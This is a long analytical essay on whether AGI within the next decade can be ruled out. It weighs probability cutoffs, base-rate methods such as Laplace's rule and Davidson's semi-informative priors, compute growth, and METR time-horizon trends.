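| 1 percent | no limit stated | 10 metres | The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning |
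| 1 percent | 50 years | 50 metres | Space agencies start planning possible missions |
| 10 percent | 20 years | 20 metres | Planners start preparing on the ground |

SMPAG explains the 1 percent threshold as a compromise between "not being overly alarmist" and warning early enough, and as a figure people and governments can understand. Missions to study an asteroid are considered further ahead of a possible impact because they need decades of lead time. Preparation on the ground starts later, when the impact is more likely and closer and planners can work out which places lie in the asteroid's path. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids* records that the 1 percent rule was applied in January 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact reached 1.3 percent and the UN's space office sent all member states its first such formal notice.

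Governments could adapt the asteroid rules to AGI. At 1 percent, they could tell the public, measure progress and begin the preparations that take longest, keeping expensive or disruptive measures for 10 percent. But the asteroid rules work because astronomers calculate the chance of impact from a measured orbit and refine it with further observations. No comparable measurement exists for AGI, and informed people can disagree as widely as Anna and Ben. If a treaty came into force automatically at 10 percent, its opponents would argue that the probability was still below that.

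SMPAG's worry about alarmism also came up in the 2018 discussion. One participant feared that if people who work on AI safety talked loudly about AGI within ten years, their reputation would suffer when the ten years passed without anything like it. The essay's author replied that how a claim looks is separate from the best estimate. That is true, but how a claim looks does matter to the cutoff for a public warning, because *C* includes the damage from false alarms. Even if forecasters get their probabilities exactly right, 99 out of 100 warnings issued at a probability of 1 percent will be false alarms.

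### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The formula has the uncomfortable consequence that, however small *p* is, a large enough *B* will make the precaution worth taking. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always raise the reward until the expected benefit exceeds the value of your wallet. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value determine decisions in this way.

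One remedy is a fixed cutoff. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". The idea is centuries old. The Comte de Buffon put the cutoff at 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, which most people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds, and the mathematician Émile Borel chose one in a million. Monton's cutoff is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion, so Buffon's is 200 billion times as large. Monton accepts that no figure is uniquely correct and calls the choice "subjective within reason".

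All of these cutoffs are far below the ones people propose for AGI. Anna's 0.2 percent is twenty times Buffon's cutoff, so she can't use these cutoffs to justify ignoring AGI by 2031. The forum commenter who put AGI by 2035 at much less than 0.01 percent could use Buffon's, but would need an estimate more than a hundred billion times lower to use Monton's.

An action's chance of success can fall below these cutoffs even when the chance of AGI doesn't, because success depends on several things at once. Suppose AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving, it has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and a programme has a 1 percent chance of preventing that catastrophe. The chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe is one in a million. Thorstad makes a similar point about arguments that defend one doubtful claim after another by giving each a small probability. If eight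 independent claims each have a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's cutoff.

Later critics doubt that any fixed cutoff can work. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points to cases like a fair lottery with a billion tickets. A person who ignored every outcome below one in a million would have to ignore every ticket, although one is certain to win. They would need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep, and on one horn of the dilemma, that procedure brings fanaticism back. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who ignores everything below a cutoff will be indifferent between two risks below it, even if one is much smaller. If Anna treated 0.2 percent as zero, she would have no reason to welcome a free measure that cut the probability to 0.02 percent.

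More careful versions avoid some of these problems. Pruss (2022) keeps every possibility but caps how good or bad the improbable extremes can count as. Kosonen discusses a version that ignores only the tails, meaning the very best and very worst outcomes. She argues that following this version wouldn't mean ignoring extinction, because extinction isn't in a tail if there is a reasonable chance of something worse and of something better, as she thinks there is.

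Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must accept at least one of three things: tiny chances of huge gains can outweigh a sure thing (fanaticism), people may pass up huge gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that the arguments for fanaticism either count against only the less plausible moderate views or raise problems for fanatics as well. A person deciding whether near-term AGI is ruled out can usually leave this dispute open, because it concerns chances of one in ten thousand and much less, and very few published estimates for the next ten years are that low.

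### How the cutoff depends on dividing time

Pruss thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is that they add up over a long enough run. For AGI they add up within a decade. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly. The chance in any one year, if AGI has not arrived before, is the hazard rate *h*. AGI stays away for all ten years with probability (1 − *h*)¹⁰, which must equal 0.9, so

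*h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05 percent.

The same calculation gives 0.09 percent for each of the 120 months and about 0.003 percent, or 1 in 35,000, for each day, which is below even Buffon's cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 percent, this forecaster can't rule out AGI this decade or, by a narrow margin, this year, but can rule it out this month and can say so again every month for ten years.

Ben has the same problem. His 20 percent over five years is about 0.4 percent a month, so with a 1 percent cutoff he too could rule out AGI each month. Anna has the opposite problem. Her 0.2 percent over five years is well below 1 percent, but at a constant rate it passes 1 percent after about 25 years. Unless the 1 percent cutoff comes with a time horizon, both of them can say either that AGI is ruled out or that it isn't.

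Barrington makes the objection in general form. If people ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a cutoff, what they do depends on how they divide up the possibilities, and nothing in the world determines which division to use. A sceptic could divide by laboratory instead of by time, splitting "AGI by 2031" into AGI from each of twenty laboratories and ruling out each laboratory in turn.

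Road safety raises the same problem. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They conclude that acting on a one in a million chance can be reasonable. One reply is that people wear seat belts as a habit rather than deciding on each trip, and the habit guards against the lifetime chance of dying in a crash, which is about 1 in 100.

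The formula *C* / *B* avoids this problem if the cost is divided along with the time. Suppose the 10 billion dollar programme is spread over ten years, at 1 billion a year, and each year's spending protects against AGI arriving in that year, with the same benefit of 1 trillion dollars. The yearly cutoff is then 0.1 percent, and it would be a mistake to keep it at 1 percent. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10 percent chance for the decade, or 1.05 percent for the year, is about ten times over the cutoff in both cases. The same holds for months or days.

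Some costs can't be divided this way, because a treaty or a new research field needs years of work before it protects anybody. The horizon should then be at least as long as the preparation. SMPAG, for example, allows fifty years for missions and twenty for work on the ground. Whether AGI can be ruled out this year makes no difference to a precaution that would take five years to set up.

### If the risk is not neglected, or nothing can be done

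Fergusq made two further replies to Chappell that would hold even if AGI had a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade. Both come from a framework that effective altruists use to choose causes, which favors those that are important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that extra effort makes a difference.

According to fergusq, AI risk is not neglected, because the major AI companies, many other organisations and some governments already take it very seriously. This is a claim about *B* in the formula. If others have already paid for the most useful precautions, the next billion dollars will buy less protection, so the cutoff for spending it goes up. That is a fair argument against giving one's own money to AI safety, and David Mathers, who defended Chappell's side in the same discussion, gives his to animal welfare. But it doesn't follow that the risk never deserved a response,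 since the argument depends on other people having responded. Mathers thought society as a whole should probably spend something on the possibility of AGI within ten years, and said that even a 0.5 percent chance would be worth worrying about.

On tractability, Fergusq goes further and argues that nobody can research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and that lawmakers don't know what to regulate, short of banning AI research altogether. If this were right, *B* would be zero, and even a high probability of AGI wouldn't justify any spending. But people do prepare for particular dangers before they appear. NASA and the US emergency management agency had held two exercises with imaginary asteroids by the time SMPAG drew up its rules. In one, the players had about seven years' warning and used it to design a mission to deflect the object. The comparison is limited because engineers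 know how an asteroid moves, while nobody knows how AGI will work. The objection is therefore stronger against technical research on a system of unknown design than against measuring progress or planning who would decide what in an emergency.

Neither objection affects whether the probability of near-term AGI falls below the cutoff. A doctor doesn't rule out a disease because it is untreatable. If fergusq is right about tractability, there could be a 20 percent chance of near-term AGI and still nothing useful we could do about it.

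Another commenter on Chappell's argument guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million, and knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. The commenter agreed that some investigation and precautions were worthwhile but did not consider more urgent. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to about 800 expected deaths over the decade. If that were the only danger, and ignoring future generations, it would justify some spending but would rank far below road accidents.

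This estimate is consistent with Chappell's 1 percent for ASI within a decade only if ASI would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction by then. Chappell would find that much too confident. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, including permanent losses short of extinction, at 0.1 to 5 percent, though he admits that the numbers are "basically made-up". The commenter may think that ASI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, that it would be quite safe, or that any disaster would take more than ten years to unfold. Only the first view is a reason to call near-term AGI unlikely, and someone who holds either of the others could agree with Ben's 20 percent.

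## Starting from a base rate

A cutoff is useful only if there is an estimate to compare it with. One way to get a first estimate is to ignore almost everything about current AI and use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents this as a thought experiment. You have been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year you learn only what resources are going into the field and whether anybody has built AGI. You then have to estimate the probability of AGI by some later year.

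A person in this position has never heard of language models, so their answer is only a starting point. It is still useful because it shows how much of a forecast comes from evidence about AI and how much from what the forecaster already believed.

### Converting between one, ten and twenty years

Base rates usually come as a chance per year, while people argue about decades. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance that AGI arrives within *n* years is

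1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The table uses this formula to convert three ten-year estimates.

| Chance within 10 years | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years | Wait for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent | about 340 years |
| 10 percent | 1.05 percent | 19 percent | 41 percent | 66 years |
| 20 percent | 2.2 percent | 36 percent | 67 percent | 31 years |

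For small chances, dividing by ten is accurate enough. The last column is a useful check on a forecaster's consistency. Someone who gives AGI a 2 percent chance within ten years and has a median forty years away must expect the hazard to rise steeply, because a constant hazard would put the median more than three centuries away.

Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) puts the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2 percent. A commenter suggested that this might translate to 5 to 10 percent within twenty years. With a constant hazard, it translates to only 2 to 4 percent. To get from 1 percent after ten years to 5 percent after twenty, the chance of AGI in the second decade must be about 4 percent if the first passes without it. To get from 2 percent to 10, it must be about 8 percent. The commenter therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the chance per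 decade would quadruple.

In 2018, a person could look at the best AI systems and conclude that AGI was at least several years off, while being much less sure about the 2030s. But that is a belief about how AI will develop, and the forecaster has to defend it separately from the base rate.

### A quarter in a century

David Mathers worked out a rough base rate in the discussion of Chappell's argument. He supposed that AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next hundred years. Dividing this evenly gives 2.5 percent per decade. He then cut the figure for the next decade by a factor of five, to 0.5 percent. (A constant hazard would give 2.8 percent for the first decade instead of 2.5, because later decades only count if AGI hasn't arrived already. The difference is trivial beside the uncertainty in the 25 percent, which Mathers admitted might be far too high.)

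Mathers offered the fivefold cut as a concession to sceptics and didn't derive it from anything. If the next decade gets only 0.5 percent, the other nine must total 24.5 percent, or about 2.7 percent each. The cut therefore makes AGI much less likely in the next ten years than in each later decade. Chappell would adjust in the other direction, because he thinks superintelligence is disproportionately likely in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously.

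The AI researcher fergusq started from a chance of superintelligence far below 1 percent in any given decade, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If each decade has roughly the same chance, either the possible arrival dates span much more than a thousand years or there is a large chance that superintelligence never arrives. Someone could hold either view, but neither follows from simply not knowing whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

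### Laplace's rule of succession

Mathers took his 25 percent as a supposition, but a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculates a probability from only a record of past successes and failures. In his example, you know only that the sun has risen on every one of *N* days. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown probability *p* of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after you add two days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

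For AGI, each year of research is a trial and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). At the end of 2020, after 64 years, that was 1 in 66. The chance of another sixteen failures in a row was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure as too high. The rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Because the rule's estimates start far too high, they are still too high after 64 failures. Its early estimates also depend on the length chosen for a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the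 chance of AGI in the first decade rises from 91 to 99 percent, and if a trial is two years, it falls to 83 percent.

### Replacing the 50 percent

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaces the initial 50 percent with a smaller number, 1/*N*. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. In general, *N* is close to the number of years in which you would have said, in 1956, that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving. With *N* = 300, for example, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first 299 years of research and a 25 percent chance in the first 100.

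To choose *N*, Davidson compares AGI with four other kinds of event.

| Comparison | Evidence | Suggested first-year chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than half of one should arrive per decade | Below 1/100 |
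| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The eleven technologies in the first row all succeeded, which makes research look more reliable than it is. The figure of 1/300 is cautious partly to allow for this. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50.

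By the end of 2026, researchers have failed for seventy years, at least by the stricter definitions of AGI. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is

1 − (*N* + 69) / (*N* + 79) = 10 / (*N* + 79).

| *N* | Chance in the first year of research | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 50 percent | 1.4 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 0.59 percent | 5.6 percent |
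| 300 | 0.33 percent | 0.27 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.093 percent | 0.9 percent |

The result falls below 1 percent when *N* exceeds 921. Two people can accept the same history and formula and still disagree about whether AGI within ten years is "ruled out" at a 1 percent cutoff, because one would have guessed 300 years in 1956 and the other 1,000. Both guesses are within Davidson's preferred range. Mathers's two figures, 2.5 percent and 0.5 percent a decade, correspond to *N* values of about 320 and 1,900.

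The table shows that decades of failed research cannot by themselves justify a very low estimate, although people often argue that they make AGI very unlikely to come soon. Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's estimate of the yearly chance from 50 percent to 1.4 percent. With *N* = 1,000, they cut it only from 0.1 percent to 0.093 percent, because anyone who expected AGI to take a thousand years already expected the first seventy to fail. A very low estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the belief that AGI was going to take many centuries, and sceptics have to defend that belief directly.

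Fergusq points out that in 1843 Ada Lovelace, writing about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, warned against exaggerated ideas of what the machine could do. Computing seemed to be advancing very fast, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, did not appear until 1945. Fergusq concludes that fast early progress is a poor guide to what comes next. That is fair, but as a base rate the example supports the view that near-term AGI cannot be ruled out. A wait of about a century suggests an *N* of about 100, which gives AGI a 5.6 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years. One case is weak evidence, though, particularly one that we remember because it succeeded.

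The same formula applies to Anna's and Ben's estimates, and gives a chance of 5 / (*N* + 74) for the five years to the end of 2031. Anna's 0.2 percent requires an *N* of about 2,400, which is more sceptical than Davidson's preferred range but within the limit of what he thinks anyone could justify. Even Laplace's rule gives only 6.6 percent, well below Ben's 20 percent, so Ben must be relying on something he knows about AI, or counting failures from much later than 1956.

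There is a case for a later start. Davidson considers counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as the human brain has, according to an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith. We might learn little from failures before then. Starting in 2000 raises Davidson's 2021 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 12 percent with *N* = 100, but makes no visible difference with *N* = 1,000.

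A sceptic could instead start counting much earlier, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2 percent, whatever *N* is. But people developed far less new technology in a year of the Bronze Age than they do in a year now. If years are weighted by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only about 220 modern years, and most of the reduction disappears.

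### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of how hard people are trying. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In the first, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent a year for the US research workforce over most of the twentieth century and since. Each year therefore contains more trials than in a typical field, and the central estimate for 2036 doubles from 4 to 8 percent.

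In the second, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them, which meant many trials would take place by 2036. This raises the central estimate to 15 percent, but that estimate depends heavily on a forecast of spending. Davidson tried costs from 100 million to 100 billion dollars for the largest training run in 2036.

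Davidson's overall estimate combines the three methods and gives an initial weight of 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights to account for the failure to develop AGI so far. If one method had given AGI an 80 percent chance by 2020 and another had given it 1 percent, an equal split between them would become about 17 to 83, because the first gave the actual outcome only a 20 percent chance while the second gave it 99 percent. His final estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With inputs he considers quite extreme, the figure can be as low as 1 percent or as high as 18.

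That 8 percent is now out of date. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. A fall like this happens mostly because fewer years remain before 2036, and only slightly because the additional unsuccessful years make AGI look harder. In the simple yearly version with *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 percent at the end of 2020 to 2.6 percent at the end of 2026, while the hazard rate falls only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

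A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, thought the whole approach was useless. They argued that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones. Nobody in 1957 could have built AGI within a year, even with luck. Davidson concedes that the trials are unrealistic, but says they are only a convenient way to spread probability over the amount of effort AGI might take. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the chance of AGI each year, if it hasn't already arrived, starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. When he chose the inputs so that both models gave AGI the same chance in the first hundred years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after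 about fifty years.

They agree because the step-by-step model contains no information about how many steps are left, so there could be just one. Adding that information can change the answer a lot. Davidson gives an example in which three independent breakthroughs are still missing and each would have had a 50 percent chance in its first year. The chance of all three by 2036 is then only 0.8 percent, rising to 22 percent by 2120. Showing that several unrelated breakthroughs are missing would therefore be a much better argument for scepticism than pointing to seventy years of failure.

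Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence of this kind, including how capable current systems are. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, informed people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived, so the omission may now make the figures too low.

### Too many upheavals

Some people reach 10 percent by a shorter route. They say that we are so ignorant about the future of AI that we shouldn't be confident either way, and that 10 percent for AGI within ten years is a suitably modest figure. Baumann objects that the same reasoning would apply to much else. We are also ignorant about advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the global financial system. If each of these gets 10 percent for the next ten years, and we keep adding to the list, some upheaval becomes nearly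 certain. With twenty independent events, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

History doesn't look like that, so Baumann concludes that ignorance should give each event a much lower probability.

The events might not be independent, since a nuclear war could also bring down the financial system. That would change the 88 percent figure, but the argument from ignorance would still fail. Twenty events at 10 percent each mean an average of two upheavals per decade, which is far too many, whether or not the events are independent.

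Davidson faced the same difficulty. A commenter on his forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the method should work equally well for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had anticipated this. In the second row of his table of comparisons, he limits the first-year chance so that the method doesn't predict too many transformative technologies. At 2.6 percent, the figure for *N* = 300, twenty such events would average about one every two decades, which is still frequent but much less so than two per decade.

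Baumann's objection works against 10 percent as a measure of pure ignorance. The usual reply is that we aren't equally ignorant about everything on the list. One commenter pointed out that there is plenty of data on wars and financial crises, which should replace the 10 percent. For a technology, it matters whether anyone is seriously trying to build it. Mathers argues that AGI deserves less scepticism than most dramatic possibilities because some of the world's largest and most innovative companies say or hint that they are building it, investors keep funding them, and leading scientists think they may succeed. Davidson similarly distinguishes AGI from the philosopher's stone. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries, and it may well be impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

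This reply is a good reason to put AGI above most items on Baumann's list, but it is no longer an argument from ignorance. Baumann says we are not that ignorant, because AGI would result from a broad trend we can study, unlike the hashtags that will be popular in May 2038. A forecaster who moves from Davidson's central estimate of 2.6 percent to 10 percent multiplies the odds by about four. Investment alone can't justify all of that increase, because the estimate already assumes that a serious field is trying to build AGI.

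## Arguments that raise the estimate to 2–10 or 10–20 percent

The rest of the increase has to come from evidence about AI itself. In 2018 people pointed mainly to the growth of computing power, but now they point mainly to the growing length of tasks that AI can finish on its own. Few people deny that both have grown very fast, but there is disagreement about whether the growth leads to AGI and whether it can last long enough to get there.

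### Computing power in 2018

Brockman told Congress that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, which is almost elevenfold growth a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford this growth and what AI might achieve before the money ran out.

The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. Carey put its cost at about 10 million dollars. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than experiments were growing, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend 20 billion dollars on one experiment could sustain the trend for about four years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years if it spent 1 percent of GDP, as it did at the peak of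 the Manhattan Project. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

That might still be long enough. Carey also estimated the computation needed to simulate the first eighteen years of a human brain's life. Published estimates differ enormously, but the trend would pass the median estimate within 3.5 years. An AI that learned as efficiently as a child, from similar data, could then in principle match an eighteen-year-old. If researchers had to simulate the brain's evolution to find the right design, they would need many more decades.

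Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, draws a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If computing power was growing faster than people had realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. Suppose someone watching AI from 2012 to 2018 assumed that the computing power used in the largest experiments had grown a hundredfold, or two factors of ten. It had really grown 300,000-fold, or about five and a half factors of ten. The progress was the same, so each factor of ten had produced only a little over a third as much as this person thought. Faster growth also means reaching Carey's limits sooner. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow soon, and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then. He notes that in other sciences people usually treat rapidly rising spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on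 research without finding new drugs any faster.

Garfinkel also argues that a good version of the optimistic argument would need an estimate of how much computation a human-level system requires, based on evidence other than recent AI progress. Someone would then have to show that the trend will reach that amount before it stops, and that having it would be nearly enough to train such a system. He doubts that anyone can make all of this convincing. Even if someone could, the new data would mainly change the estimate of when computing power passes the threshold, perhaps to five years away instead of ten, and would provide little evidence about whether passing it is enough.

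Garfinkel was right that the pace could not last. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the growth in training computation at a little over fourfold a year for the deep learning era as a whole. But few people were underwhelmed by the result. This suggests that the returns on computation were better than the pessimistic reading implied, although better algorithms also contributed, so computation alone may not have been enough.

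### Baumann's 1 to 2 percent

In late 2018, Baumann put the probability of AGI within ten years at 1 to 2 percent at most, based on the progress people could see. He argued that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. The most recent candidate was AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he wasn't convinced that even this counted. He wanted to see something like a system that trained on a single game and could then play many others well.

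Baumann saw no good reason to expect progress to speed up soon, though it was possible. Technologies that attract serious investment usually improve gradually, as the top speed of cars did. AI couldn't do much to accelerate its own development until it was already very capable. People were already so excited about AI that he doubted more excitement could speed up research by orders of magnitude, particularly if talented researchers were scarce.

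People who put the chance at 10 percent could reply that our sense of what counts as ground-breaking is unreliable. One commenter quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observes that in nature each tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to roughly one step in the series from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans. The step from insect to lizard seems much smaller to us than the step from crow to primate. AI that went from insect to lizard abilities in a few years might therefore be advancing very fast without impressing anyone.

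Baumann justified an estimate of 1 percent by the lack of ground-breaking results, so by his reasoning a steady supply of them justifies a higher estimate. Language models have since shown something close to the transfer between domains that he asked for, because a single model can now write, program and do mathematics.

### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely cited measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI model attempt each task about eight times. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length, and the model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50 percent. A horizon of twelve hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person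 twelve hours, though the model may need far less time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these horizons:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By May 2026 the figure had reached sixteen hours, for Anthropic's Mythos. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The recent pace is faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which means doubling in under four months.

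Suppose AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 7.4 doublings from twelve hours in February 2026. Horizons would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030 if they doubled every seven months, and in mid-2028 if they doubled every four. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but starting from 5 hours instead of 12 delays the date by only five to nine months.

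The doubling time therefore matters more than the exact horizons, and it has proved robust so far. METR usually treats the human time for a task as a known quantity, although it may come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

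Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the jump from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive, but it can't explain the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the following fourteen months. During that rise, the time horizon doubled about every three and a half months, in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

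Critics object mostly to what people infer from the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that success half the time is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 percent success, which is much shorter. Reliability matters most when a job has many steps. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes twenty steps without error only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. The same arithmetic can also support the optimists' case, because a modest gain in reliability can suddenly make a system useful.

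Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic in ways METR itself lists. Unlike in much real work, a computer scores the result, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. In its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

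A long horizon on such tasks is therefore not the same as AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point about the original 2025 study, which many people took as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The trend is still useful evidence. Someone who expects AI to stall before it can do long projects has to say at what length, and horizons have already passed several lengths at which a sceptic might have expected them to stop growing.

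### Why the chance may be concentrated before the early 2030s

In early 2025 Todd argued that the inputs behind AI progress could keep growing at their recent rates until about 2028, and perhaps until 2032, but not much longer. Companies were using about four times as much computation each year to train their leading models, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together, these give a twelvefold yearly increase in what he calls effective compute.

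By 2028 this would mean training runs costing about 10 billion dollars, which the largest companies can afford. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and the one after that trillions. Todd expected AI chips to use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need at least 40 percent. Research also requires more and more people, since each discovery makes the next harder to find. OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years. If effective compute grew by only 50 percent a year, an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than fourteen years instead of two and a half.

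Todd concludes that either AI becomes able to transform the world by around 2030 or progress slows a great deal. He considers the two about equally likely, though he says his figure varies between 30 and 80 percent depending on the day. He thinks anyone who gives AGI less than a 10 percent chance before 2030 is clearly overconfident.

The limits on growth affect when AGI is likely to arrive, but they don't show that present methods can produce it. Suppose these methods have a 20 percent chance of ever doing so. If that chance is spread evenly over forty years, the chance for the next ten years is 5 percent. If half of it falls in the next ten years, because the inputs are growing fastest then, the chance is 10 percent. But if someone gives present methods only a 2 percent chance of ever producing AGI, this argument can't raise their estimate above 2 percent.

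Part of the recent speedup may end even sooner than Todd's limits suggest. Reasoning models such as o1 are trained with reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and practise whatever worked. Companies spent very little on this training at first, so they could expand it enormously at low cost. The LessWrong post on tenfold growth expects horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computation. Its author still had a median of about three years for AGI.

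### The AI Futures model

AI might get past Todd's limits by taking over part of the research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds this possibility into its forecasts. Its model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where AI can do an AI company's coding. From then on, in the model, AI speeds up AI research, so the next milestone comes sooner. The model gives a range of dates because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to do that coding, or how much faster the research will go.

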